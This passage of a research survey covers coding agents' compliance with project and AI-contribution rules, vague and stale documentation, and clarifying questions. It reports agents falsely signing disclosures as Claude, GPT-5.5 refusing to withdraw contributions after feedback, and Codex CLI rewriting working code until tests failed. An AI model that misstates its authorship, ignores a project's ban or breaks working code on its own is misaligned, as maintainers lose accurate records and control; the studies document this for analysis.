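Rules about AI assistance had the lowest compliance. They make up 4% of the rules but about 39% of the violations in the runs with a link, because they apply to almost every contribution. The low compliance is partly due to the benchmark's design. Eighteen checkers, most of them for AI rules, cover duties that only a human can perform, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change. An agent working alone can fail these checks but can't pass them. This affects between a quarter and a half of the AI rules, so even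 a perfect agent would score poorly on AI rules overall.

### Rules that require an agent to stop

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested compliance with rules about AI more closely. It used 106 real issues from 49 repositories, each with one of four kinds of rule. The rules required contributors to disclose AI help, run certain checks or leave a step to a human, or they banned AI-written code entirely.

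Four agents first worked without help and opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting files that load automatically. In other runs, the researchers quoted the rule in an instruction file. They also tested feedback, in which an agent that broke a rule got one message identifying the rule and telling it to correct its work. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

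| Rule | No help | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI help | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Don't contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule raised disclosure for three of the four agents but had almost no effect on whether they ran the checks, although Yang and colleagues' abstract says it helps with both. Feedback worked much better than quoting for both kinds of rule, much as ContextCov's checks did in Sharma's experiment. But the feedback in Yang and colleagues' experiment was always right about which rule the agent had broken, while a real checker would sometimes be wrong.

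Some disclosures were also false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude. The program that runs the agent has the model's name, so it could add the disclosure itself.

Almost nothing made the agents stop. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs after feedback to withdraw it. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily add to their work but resist undoing it because their training rewards finished tasks. That is plausible, but the measure is also strict. Only an explicit refusal counted as compliance, so an agent that wrote the fix and warned its user about the ban would have failed. The prompt also asked the agent to fix the issue, and it isn't obvious that a repository rule should override the user's request before anyone submits the code.

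A project can't rely on a written ban. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing it outside the agent, for example with an automatic check that blocks the merge.

### Rules compared with general documentation

The benefit in SWE-CC could have come from any extra text about the project. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents no added text, general documentation generated by the tool CodeWiki, or rules from the paper's own system, RepoNorm.

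RepoNorm takes rules from contributor guides and configuration files, and it also infers unwritten ones from the code. In the template library Jinja, for example, it might find that two filters (functions that transform a value in a template) return an "undefined" value when their input is empty. It would then check whether other filters do the same. The filter `sum` normally returns zero for empty input and `join` returns an empty string, so RepoNorm would narrow the rule to filters that pick one element from their input. It stores each rule with its exceptions and supporting evidence, and sorts the rules by the folders they apply to.

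The experiment covered 121 tasks in six Python projects. All of them were new features, so the results may not carry over exactly to repairs. The table shows compliance with contribution rules, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations.

| Model | No added text | General documentation | RepoNorm's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
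| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

RepoNorm's rules raised compliance by 8 to 15 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 32% to 45% over the score without added text. The general documentation barely changed compliance. Explaining how a project works may help an agent write the code, but the agent still has to work out what its maintainers expect of contributors.

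In one task, an agent extended a Jinja filter, wrote tests and updated the docstring. Its code passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent did not add the changelog entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires. The task description did not mention the changelog.

Compliance with rules about the software's behaviour, such as keeping it compatible with existing programs, showed no clear change. Two models already followed about 95% of these rules without help, so they had little room to improve. The share of tasks that passed every functional test rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but these gains were not statistically significant.

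Even with RepoNorm's rules, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed all the tests and followed every applicable rule in only 10 of the 121 tasks, compared with 4 without them. The rules were also imperfect, with 86% of a sample judged correct.

### Design constraints from code review

Many of a project's expectations are never written into its guidelines. Reviewers explain them in individual pull requests, so a contributor who wasn't part of the discussion may not know about them. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects such expectations into a benchmark called SWE-Shield.

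Their extraction system, DesignHunter, works in four steps.

1. It divides each review discussion into groups of six comments, and a language model extracts the design suggestions and the reasons for them.
2. It compares the code before and after the discussion to see whether the developers adopted each suggestion.
3. It groups similar suggestions from different pull requests.
4. The model merges each group into a design constraint, which describes a problem, the accepted ways to solve it and the conditions under which each applies.

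One constraint is that Django's `lock()` function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, because catching the broader `OSError` would change behaviour that existing programs rely on. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`.

DesignHunter produced 10,885 constraints. The researchers matched some of them to issues and, after manual review, kept 1,787 issue-constraint pairs, covering 495 issues in six projects. A constraint can appear in more than one pair. The researchers left out simple style rules, so SWE-Shield covers different kinds of rules from SWE-CC.

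Yu and colleagues use two main rates:

Design satisfaction rate = issues whose patch meets every applicable constraint / all issues

Design violation rate = issues whose patch breaks at least one applicable constraint / all issues

The two rates don't add up to 100%, because for some patches no constraint applies. They also can't be compared directly with SWE-CC's percentages. SWE-CC counts each rule separately, while SWE-Shield counts a patch that meets three constraints and breaks a fourth as a violation.

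Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it met the constraints. To see whether guidance helped, the researchers gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their first patches. The violation rate fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37.15% to 30.80%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. Even after this revision, more than 30% of every model's patches broke at least one constraint.

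Even these modest gains may overstate how much guidance would help with a new bug. The researchers used the developers' fix to decide which constraints were relevant, and took some of the constraints from the review of that fix, but neither the fix nor its review would exist for a new bug. The experiment also did not test agents revising their patches without the constraints, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second attempt.

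The measurements are also less certain than those in SWE-CC. Three language models judged each patch by majority vote, and their verdicts matched those of human experts in 80.8% of a sample. The 6.35-point drop is about 16 issues out of roughly 250, so a small change in the judges' verdicts could noticeably affect it.

After revision with guidance, every model except GPT-5 produced fewer patches that passed the tests. This drop did not appear in SWE-CC, perhaps because meeting a design constraint often means rewriting code that already works, while correcting a commit message doesn't change the code.

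*SWE-Gate* (2026) found a similar share of violations using constraints from real reviews in 75 Python projects. Agents received the constraints with the task, but 221 (34%) of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests violated the constraints. The checks for these were executable, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

### What agents do in real projects

In all of these experiments, agents worked on assigned tasks under controlled conditions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) instead examined 6,541 commits that agents had already made in 268 public repositories. For each commit, they recovered the version of the instruction file in force at the time.

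The researchers began with 14,902 instructions but excluded most of them. Many were vague or left no trace in a commit. For example, "Run the linter" is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. A language model wrote working scripts for 4,123 of the instructions, and 2,053 of those applied to at least one commit.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. However, they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

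Some of this split comes from a lack of data. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and the 26.3% that applied to exactly one could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with five or more relevant commits, Voria and colleagues found that agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

Faulty scripts could also produce such a split. When the researchers checked 94 scripts by hand, only 71.3% correctly tested their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script like that would fail nearly every commit, even if the agent had followed the rule. Other scripts passed every commit unless they found evidence of a violation, which could make agents appear to always follow the rule.

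The scripts also examined whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so they could count a naming violation that was there before the agent's edit against the agent. Where the project's code no longer follows a written rule, an agent that imitates the code will break the rule too.

Even with perfect scripts, the study could not show that the instruction files caused the compliance, because nobody knows what the agents would have done without them. Agents might follow an instruction to use a language's standard naming style 100% of the time because models already write that way. In SWE-CC, agents followed 84% of the language-style rules even in the setting where few of them had read the guidelines. Some developers also add a rule because agents keep breaking it, which would make the files look less effective than they are, while others record habits that an agent could copy from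 the existing code.

Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such comparison, which would require running the same tasks with and without each instruction. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents almost never used `uv` unless a file mentioned it, which is good evidence that a file can change which tool an agent uses. But most of the 2,053 instructions involve something less simple than choosing a tool.

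## Ambiguous and incomplete documentation

Voria and colleagues left instructions that were too vague to check out of their study. A repair system can't ignore a vague sentence if the fix depends on it. Documentation can leave the intended behaviour unclear in four ways. The table gives two examples of each, one from a software project and one for a function that averages a column of numbers.

| Problem | Project example | Column-average example |
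|---|---|---|
| A sentence has two readings | A parser must handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it or normalising it | "Ignores empty cells" |
| The text does not mention a case | A specification omits the value that a parser should return when it fails | "Returns the mean of the column" |
| A recommendation may or may not bind | Under the 1999 HTTP standard, programs SHOULD read a two-digit year that seems more than 50 years ahead as a past year | "Empty cells should count as zero" |
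| Two current documents disagree | One document gives administrators a special privilege and another withholds it | The manual counts empty cells as zero, but the API reference skips them |

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, give all the project examples except the one from HTTP.

When a sentence in the documentation can be read two ways, nearby code often shows which reading is meant. If the parser already normalises every other part of the version number, an instruction to handle the remaining part "appropriately" probably means normalising it too. Reviewers for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* accepted this kind of ambiguity, and counted a task as underspecified only if it omitted a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer.

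Internet standards define SHOULD as marking a rule that a program may break for a good reason, while MUST allows no exceptions. The 2014 version of HTTP, for example, changed its rule for interpreting two-digit years from SHOULD to MUST. Most project documentation never defines "should", so the word could express a requirement or advice. Dang and colleagues dropped recommendations from their benchmark, but a repair system still has to decide whether to follow them.

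When two documents disagree, the system needs information about which one is authoritative, or whether a later code change made one of them wrong, because reading them more closely rarely helps.

### Averaging a column with an empty cell

The spreadsheet method described by Vitale and colleagues has a simple Python equivalent:

```python
def column_mean(cells):
    numbers = [float(c) for c in cells]
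    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

For a column holding 10, an empty cell and 20, this function crashes because Python can't convert an empty string to a number. Changing the first line in either of these ways stops the crash:

```python
# skip empty cells: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15
numbers = [float(c) for c in cells if c != ""]

# count empty cells as zero: (10 + 0 + 20) / 3 = 10
numbers = [float(c or 0) for c in cells]
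```

Which patch is correct depends on the documentation.

| Sentence in the documentation | Result it allows |
|---|---|
| "Returns the mean of the column" | 10 or 15 |
| "Accepts columns with empty cells" | 10 or 15 |
| "Ignores empty cells" | Probably 15, but 10 if the cell adds nothing to the sum and still counts as a row |
| "Divides the total by the number of rows" | 10 |
| "Counts empty cells as zero" | 10 |
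| "Averages only the cells that contain a number" | 15 |

The second sentence shows that the crash is a bug, but it doesn't help choose between the patches. A test with a column containing 0, an empty cell and 0 doesn't help either, because both patches return 0.

If empty cells should count as zero, as in Vitale and colleagues' example, the patch that skips them may do more harm than the original bug. Users notice a crash, but they could easily copy an average of 15 into a report without realising it is 50% too high.

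Documentation can describe a function's usual behavior without covering every case. For example, "Averages only the cells that contain a number" doesn't specify the result for a column in which every cell is empty. A patch that fixes a crash on empty cells by skipping them would still crash on such a column, because it would divide by zero.

### Keeping several intents open

Most repair systems commit to one interpretation of what the code is meant to do. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdverIntent-Agent, which starts from the faulty class and its failing tests, infers several possible intents, and writes patches for each.

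1. GPT-4o picks out suspicious functions and lines, and infers what the code is meant to do. AdverIntent-Agent then asks what else the code could be for if that answer is wrong, until it has three intents.
2. The model writes tests for the first intent and removes those whose expected results it doubts.
3. For each other intent, it keeps the same test inputs but changes the expected outputs. If fewer than a third of the outputs differ from those of the first intent, AdverIntent-Agent rejects the new intent and asks for another.
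4. For each intent, the model names three likely causes of the bug and writes a patch for each cause.
5. AdverIntent-Agent runs the patches on the project's tests and on the tests for their intent. The model can revise each patch up to three times.
6. The developer receives the intents with their tests and patches, and chooses the intent closest to what the code should do.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with `countUpper`, a short function that should count certain vowels in a string. In its failing test, the expected result for the input `aBCdEf` is 1. The table shows what each inferred intent implies for that input and one other, with positions counted from 0.

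| Inferred intent | Result for `aBCdEf` | Result for `AeioOU` |
|---|---|---|
| Count all uppercase vowels | 1 | 3 |
| Count uppercase vowels at even positions | 1 | 2 |
| Count all vowels at even positions | 2 | 3 |

The failing test rules out the last intent but fits the other two, which are to count all uppercase vowels or only those at even positions. For the input `AeioOU`, the first gives 3 and the second gives 2, but choosing between them requires knowing which answer is correct. The correct intent was to count only those at even positions, so a patch that counted all uppercase vowels would have passed the original test and been wrong.

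#### Results and the final choice

AdverIntent-Agent correctly fixed 77 of 835 Defects4J bugs and 105 of the 164 bugs in HumanEval-Java, a set of short exercises. On each benchmark, it fixed three more bugs than the best earlier system in the comparison. When the researchers gave it the fault's location, it fixed 141 Defects4J bugs, over 20 fewer than RepairAgent or ChatRepair.

Ye and colleagues checked whether the inferred intents matched the developers' intent for 300 of the Defects4J bugs. GPT-4o derived the developers' intent from their fixes and compared it with the inferred intents. The first inferred intent matched for 62.0% of the bugs, and at least one of the three matched for 81.7%.

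However, two or more of the intents matched for 55% of the bugs, which shouldn't happen if the intents really conflicted. Either many of them differed only in unimportant ways, or GPT-4o judged them too leniently.

A matching intent also rarely led to a correct patch. AdverIntent-Agent fixed 36 of the 300 bugs using the first intent and 43 using all three. Some of the seven extra fixes may come from having three times as many patches to try. The generated tests removed wrong patches for 12 Defects4J bugs. On average, AdverIntent-Agent used 438,000 tokens per bug, compared with 270,000 for RepairAgent.

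Ye and colleagues argue that developers can judge a sentence about intent more easily than a patch. That is plausible for `countUpper`, but they report no experiment with developers. They also count a bug as fixed if any of its patches is correct, which assumes that the developer always chooses correctly. For 18.3% of the bugs, none of the three intents was right, so the developer would need to reject them all.

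### How often descriptions are too vague

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 38.3% of the descriptions as seriously underspecified. Each task received the harshest of three developers' ratings, so the figure is probably somewhat high.

In one of the tasks, a user of scikit-learn notices that the library ignores a `copy` argument and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" A model could make the argument work, remove it or leave it alone. The developers kept it but added a warning that it was obsolete. The test requires the exact wording of that warning, which nobody could infer from the user's report.

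The Verified subset excludes the flagged tasks, but the screening missed some flawed ones. In its 2026 audit of 138 hard Verified tasks, OpenAI found that 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. Engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, for OpenAI judged 34.1% of its 731 public tasks to be flawed. The flaws included missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that were too strict or too weak.

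Everyday requests contain even less detail. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) classified 718 real requests to coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with minor context such as a link. Only 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse.

### What missing details cost

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and tested seven models on them. The success rate on the 192 bug-fixing tasks fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Most models took slightly more steps and cost slightly more on the rewritten tasks, but the extra exploration did not make up for the missing text.

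To find out which details mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time for four of the models.

| Change to the bug report | Average change in success |
|---|---|
| Rewrite it in a casual style, keeping all the information | 0.0 points |
| Then remove links and other extras, environment details and reproduction steps | −1.8 points |
| Then remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 points |

Good documentation would describe the desired behaviour, and here that information helped more than the other details combined. The seven models did not include the strongest available, which may infer more from the code.

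Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found a larger loss. When they removed one to three kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues, success fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information appeared to matter most and expected behaviour much less, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order.

This doesn't necessarily contradict *RealSWE*, because Kim and colleagues always kept the description of the failure, while Vijayvargiya's group sometimes removed it. A description of the right behaviour probably doesn't help an agent much without a description of what went wrong.

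### Whether agents notice the gap

An agent can ask for missing information only if it notices that something is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents either a full issue from SWE-bench Verified or a summary too vague to work from. Every version of the prompt allowed questions, but some encouraged them more strongly than others. The table shows how often three of the six models made each kind of mistake.

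| Model | Prompt | Asked nothing about a vague issue | Asked about a complete issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong encouragement | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong encouragement | 6% | 93% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 distinguish underspecified issues from well-specified ones. The same encouragement made Llama ask about nearly every issue, while Qwen never asked any questions.

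These summaries were obviously vague, but gaps that appear only after the agent has started work are harder to notice. Trinh and colleagues put three to five such gaps into each of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only questions about the gaps. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps found | Questions that were relevant |
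|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The success rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to close every gap to pass. If each find is independent, an agent that finds 35% of the gaps would find all of them in an average task, which has 3.8, only about 2% of the time (0.35³·⁸ ≈ 0.02). It would be much more likely to succeed on a real bug with one gap. Still, the agents missed about two-thirds or more of the gaps, even though the models are only a few months old.

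### How much a question recovers

Agents do much better on incomplete issues when their instructions require them to ask clarifying questions. With that requirement in *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while the older Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54% of its own. The simulated user who answered the questions had the full issue and the names of the files to change, which few real users would know.

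Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested newer models on 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs. The agents had to question a simulated client before writing any code. They were building new software rather than repairing existing code, but the pattern is similar.

| Model | No questions | After questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
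| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Part of the remaining gap came from questions the agents never asked. Agents also misunderstood some answers. Across nine models, they misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

Asking users more questions doesn't always help, partly because they can't answer all of them. A user can copy a web address from an error message but is unlikely to know the internal state of a cache. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1, but the coding agent solved about as many tasks with either set of answers.

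### Asking only when the answer changes the result

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, describe a way to filter out needless questions.

1. A model lists possible questions about a requirement, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the requirement already answers.
3. It writes three programs for each of the two answers and runs all six on the same inputs.
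4. It keeps a question if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on a result and most of those for the other agree on a different result.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time and skips any that earlier answers have settled.

In the column average example, the question of whether empty cells count as zero would pass the filter, because programs written for the two answers would return 10 and 15 for the same column. A question about whether to use a loop would be rejected, because the result is the same either way. Writing three programs for each answer reduces the risk of mistaking a coding error for a real difference.

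Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on short programming problems, most of which had missing requirements. On average, CONTRA asked 38% of the questions that the benchmark lists as necessary, double the 19% asked when the models decided for themselves whether to ask. Of the questions CONTRA asked, 45% matched one on the list, compared with 42% of those the models asked on their own.

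### Guess, ask, offer alternatives or wait

A repair system that finds a gap has four options.

| Option | Cost to the developer | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | None at first, but possibly a long search for the mistake later | A wrong patch that passes every test |
| Ask | An interruption, and a delay before the repair | Missed gaps, needless questions and misunderstood answers |
| Offer alternatives | Reading several intents and choosing one | A bad choice, or a list without the right intent |
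| Leave the code unchanged | Fixing the bug by hand or living with it | The original fault remains |

None of these experiments compares all four, but a rough calculation can help in choosing between guessing and asking. If answering a question takes a developer 5 minutes and undoing a wrong patch takes an hour, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. AdverIntent-Agent's first intent was wrong for 38% of the bugs that Ye and colleagues examined. A system given more evidence than a class and its failing tests should guess better, but probably not well enough to make guessing the default.

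Guesses sometimes succeed. In one *Ambig-SWE* task, the summary left out the rule for two-digit years in HTTP dates. Qwen 3 Coder tried to quote the HTTP standard from memory, decided that the code's fixed cutoff was wrong and produced a correct fix. But it recalled a rule about date formats once with SHOULD and once with MUST, so its memory of the standard's requirements was unreliable. A guess is reasonable when the code or a well-known convention supports it and the developer can easily reverse it. The system should then state its assumption beside the patch.

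It is better to ask a question when the possible readings of the documentation give different results and someone can answer. The system should search the code and documents first. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models did this and asked fewer questions than Qwen 3 Coder, while obtaining nearly as much information. A good question also explains how the answer would change the result: "Should an empty cell count as zero, giving an average of 10, or should the function skip it, giving 15?"

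Offering alternatives suits a developer who is away while the system works, because the patches and tests are ready when they return, but it uses the most computing time. A developer can easily choose between two or three clear readings, but the number of combinations grows quickly as the documentation leaves more gaps. Four independent gaps with two readings each would produce 16 versions of the patch.

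Leaving the code unchanged makes sense when nobody can clarify the documentation and a wrong result would do more harm than the bug. A crash in a program that calculates medicine doses may be safer than a plausible but wrong number. For a program that draws charts, a provisional patch may be better. In either case, the system should report the question it couldn't settle. When BRIEF rejects a plan because it leaves such a choice open, the repair system may still guess.

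Once a developer answers, the system can add the rule to the function's comment and write a test for it. For the column average, the test would check that 10, an empty cell and 20 average to 10. The next person or model to change the function would not need to ask the same question.

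## Stale documentation

Documentation becomes stale when a later code change makes it wrong. For example, a developer may state a rule in a comment, and somebody may then change the function without updating the comment. A stale comment can still be clear, so a repair system has less reason to question it than to question a vague one.

### How often text goes stale

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories.

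1. It picks out everything in the current file that looks like part of the code, such as a function name or a file path.
2. It searches for each of these in two versions of the source code: the one from the day the developers first committed the instruction file, and the current one.
3. It flags anything that appears in the old version but not in the current one.

The checker flagged at least one reference in 82 repositories (23.0%), but only 230 of 18,048 references overall (1.3%). For example, the `AGENTS.md` of rolldown, a JavaScript bundler, still listed `packages/rolldown/src/binding.d.ts`, a file that no longer existed.

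One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flags and judged 32 (64%) genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. Many of the false alarms came from ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. At least half of the flagged repositories had only one flag, so the true share of repositories with a stale reference of this kind is probably between 15% and 20%. The checker also misses references that developers added in later edits of the file, which would make the true share higher.

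The larger study *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* covers 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. A program could not find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or build outputs. After reading a sample, the researchers estimated that 2.2% of the mentions were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files. More than half of the real errors were already wrong when they were written, so they had not become stale.

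The same researchers followed 44,732 paths that were right when written. About one in a hundred went stale each month. The median project mentions nine paths, so at that rate one would go stale roughly every 11 months. Developers fixed 61% of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

These figures cover only names and paths, which a program can look up. Neither study measures how often descriptions of behaviour go stale, which matters more for repair.

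### A test command that runs no tests

The experiments on instruction files described earlier assumed that the files were up to date. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with outdated lines, using three real lines from active repositories.

| Project | Stale line | What had changed | Later edits that left the line in place |
|---|---|---|---|
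| pyflow, which analyses Python programs | Run some of the tests with `pytest tests/ifds` | The tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` | 2 |
| aghub, a Rust project | Put the code for a new agent in `crates/core/src/agents/` | The folder had moved to a separate package | 4 |
| cog, which packages machine-learning models | The predictor interface is in `base_predictor.py` | The interface had moved to `predictor.py` | 13 |

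The researchers then put 22 small bugs into the three projects. Each bug made an existing test fail. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix the bugs in Claude Code, working from a bug report alone. The researchers tested each bug with the stale line left in place, corrected and removed, and repeated each setting five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

In one pyflow task, the bug was a reversed condition. Sonnet found and fixed it with the same search, read and edit whichever version of the line it had. The runs differed only when Sonnet checked its fix. With the stale line, it ran the documented command in roughly this form:

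```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and stopped with an error. But Sonnet had passed the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. By default, a shell reports only whether the last program in a chain succeeded, so the call counted as a success because `tail` had worked. The output did show that no tests had run, and Sonnet needed two more attempts to test the fix properly. It needed only one call in total when the line was corrected and two when the line was removed.

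The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Project | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences between projects come mostly from the tasks. Every pyflow fix ended with running tests, so agents always needed the command. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. In 12 of those 16 runs, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the report gave the function's current module. None of the cog tasks needed the file in the stale line, so the cog row shows only that an irrelevant stale line did no harm.

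Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the stale line made no difference to the fix rate. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 pyflow runs with the stale line, the first check after the fix ran no tests, which never happened with the corrected line. The bugs were easy, so there were few wrong fixes for tests to catch. On harder bugs, an agent that mistook an empty test run for a pass could submit a wrong patch, and this experiment can't show how often that would happen.

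The extra work was small. In pyflow, Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one, a difference that is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Removing the line did not reduce the number of calls from 7.8, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Removal was not fully effective in aghub either, because agents in 20 runs guessed the old folder from the layout of the code.

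No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an old path in 133 runs. They found the right place in 130 of these, but mentioned the mismatch in their final message in only 21 and never suggested correcting the line. The agents did nothing wrong, since their task was to fix a bug, but the next session would start with the same stale line. Timing also affected whether Sonnet mentioned a missing test folder. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually met the problem while checking its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet met the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

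The results come from three lines, one agent program and two models from the same company, so the percentages are not general rates.

### Rules that no error message contradicts

An agent that uses a wrong file path from the documentation gets an error immediately, but code that follows a stale convention still runs even though it breaks the project's current style.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give a real example from the database platform Supabase. After Supabase's developers moved a dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file for agents still described it as a React 18 project for another 13 days.

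Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used `logging`. There were 16 kinds of conflict, including how to store money and how to signal errors. In about half of the projects, Xu and Wu swapped the conventions in the file and the code, so a model's bias toward one convention could not explain the results. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

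The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. The rest matched neither. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, it also rewrote working code to match the file, after which the project's original tests failed in 17. In one of these, it replaced a type called `Column` with plain strings, and the tests could no longer import `Column`.

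#### The one-sentence remedy

Xu and Wu repeated the runs with one more sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The added sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
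| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 81 of 160 | 160 of 160 |

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The agent program presents the instruction file as an instruction, but the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that malicious text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, the model also ranks the stale rule in the instruction file above the code.

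The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, since a clear instruction about which source to follow might work whatever the cause. A more direct test would put the same stale rule in an ordinary document that the agent opens itself, so that the rule arrives as tool output.

#### A wrong standard or none

Xu and Wu always supplied an instruction file, so their experiment doesn't show what agents do when nobody has written the convention down. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, compared three situations over 3,385 decisions, each of which had a better option, such as storing money in whole cents instead of fractions that a computer has to round.

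| Written standard | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Requires the better practice, like the code | 100% |
| None, but the code shows the better practice | 33% |
| Requires the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than keeping it. That follows if someone knows the standard is outdated. If nobody knows, a standard with probability *p* of being right would lead to the better practice in a share *p* of decisions, compared with 33% for no standard in the table, so it is worth keeping if *p* is above about one-third. Most written rules are probably more reliable than that. Correcting the standard is better than keeping or deleting it.

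The middle row also shows that the existing code influenced the agents only weakly. They could see the better practice in use there but chose it only a third of the time.

Stale text about how a system works can mislead an agent just as quietly. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line C# multiplayer game that one developer built with Claude Code. A specification of the combat system still described the characters' old statistics after the developer had replaced them. An agent followed the specification and sent the damage calculations through the abandoned code. The result looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake.

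### When text and code disagree

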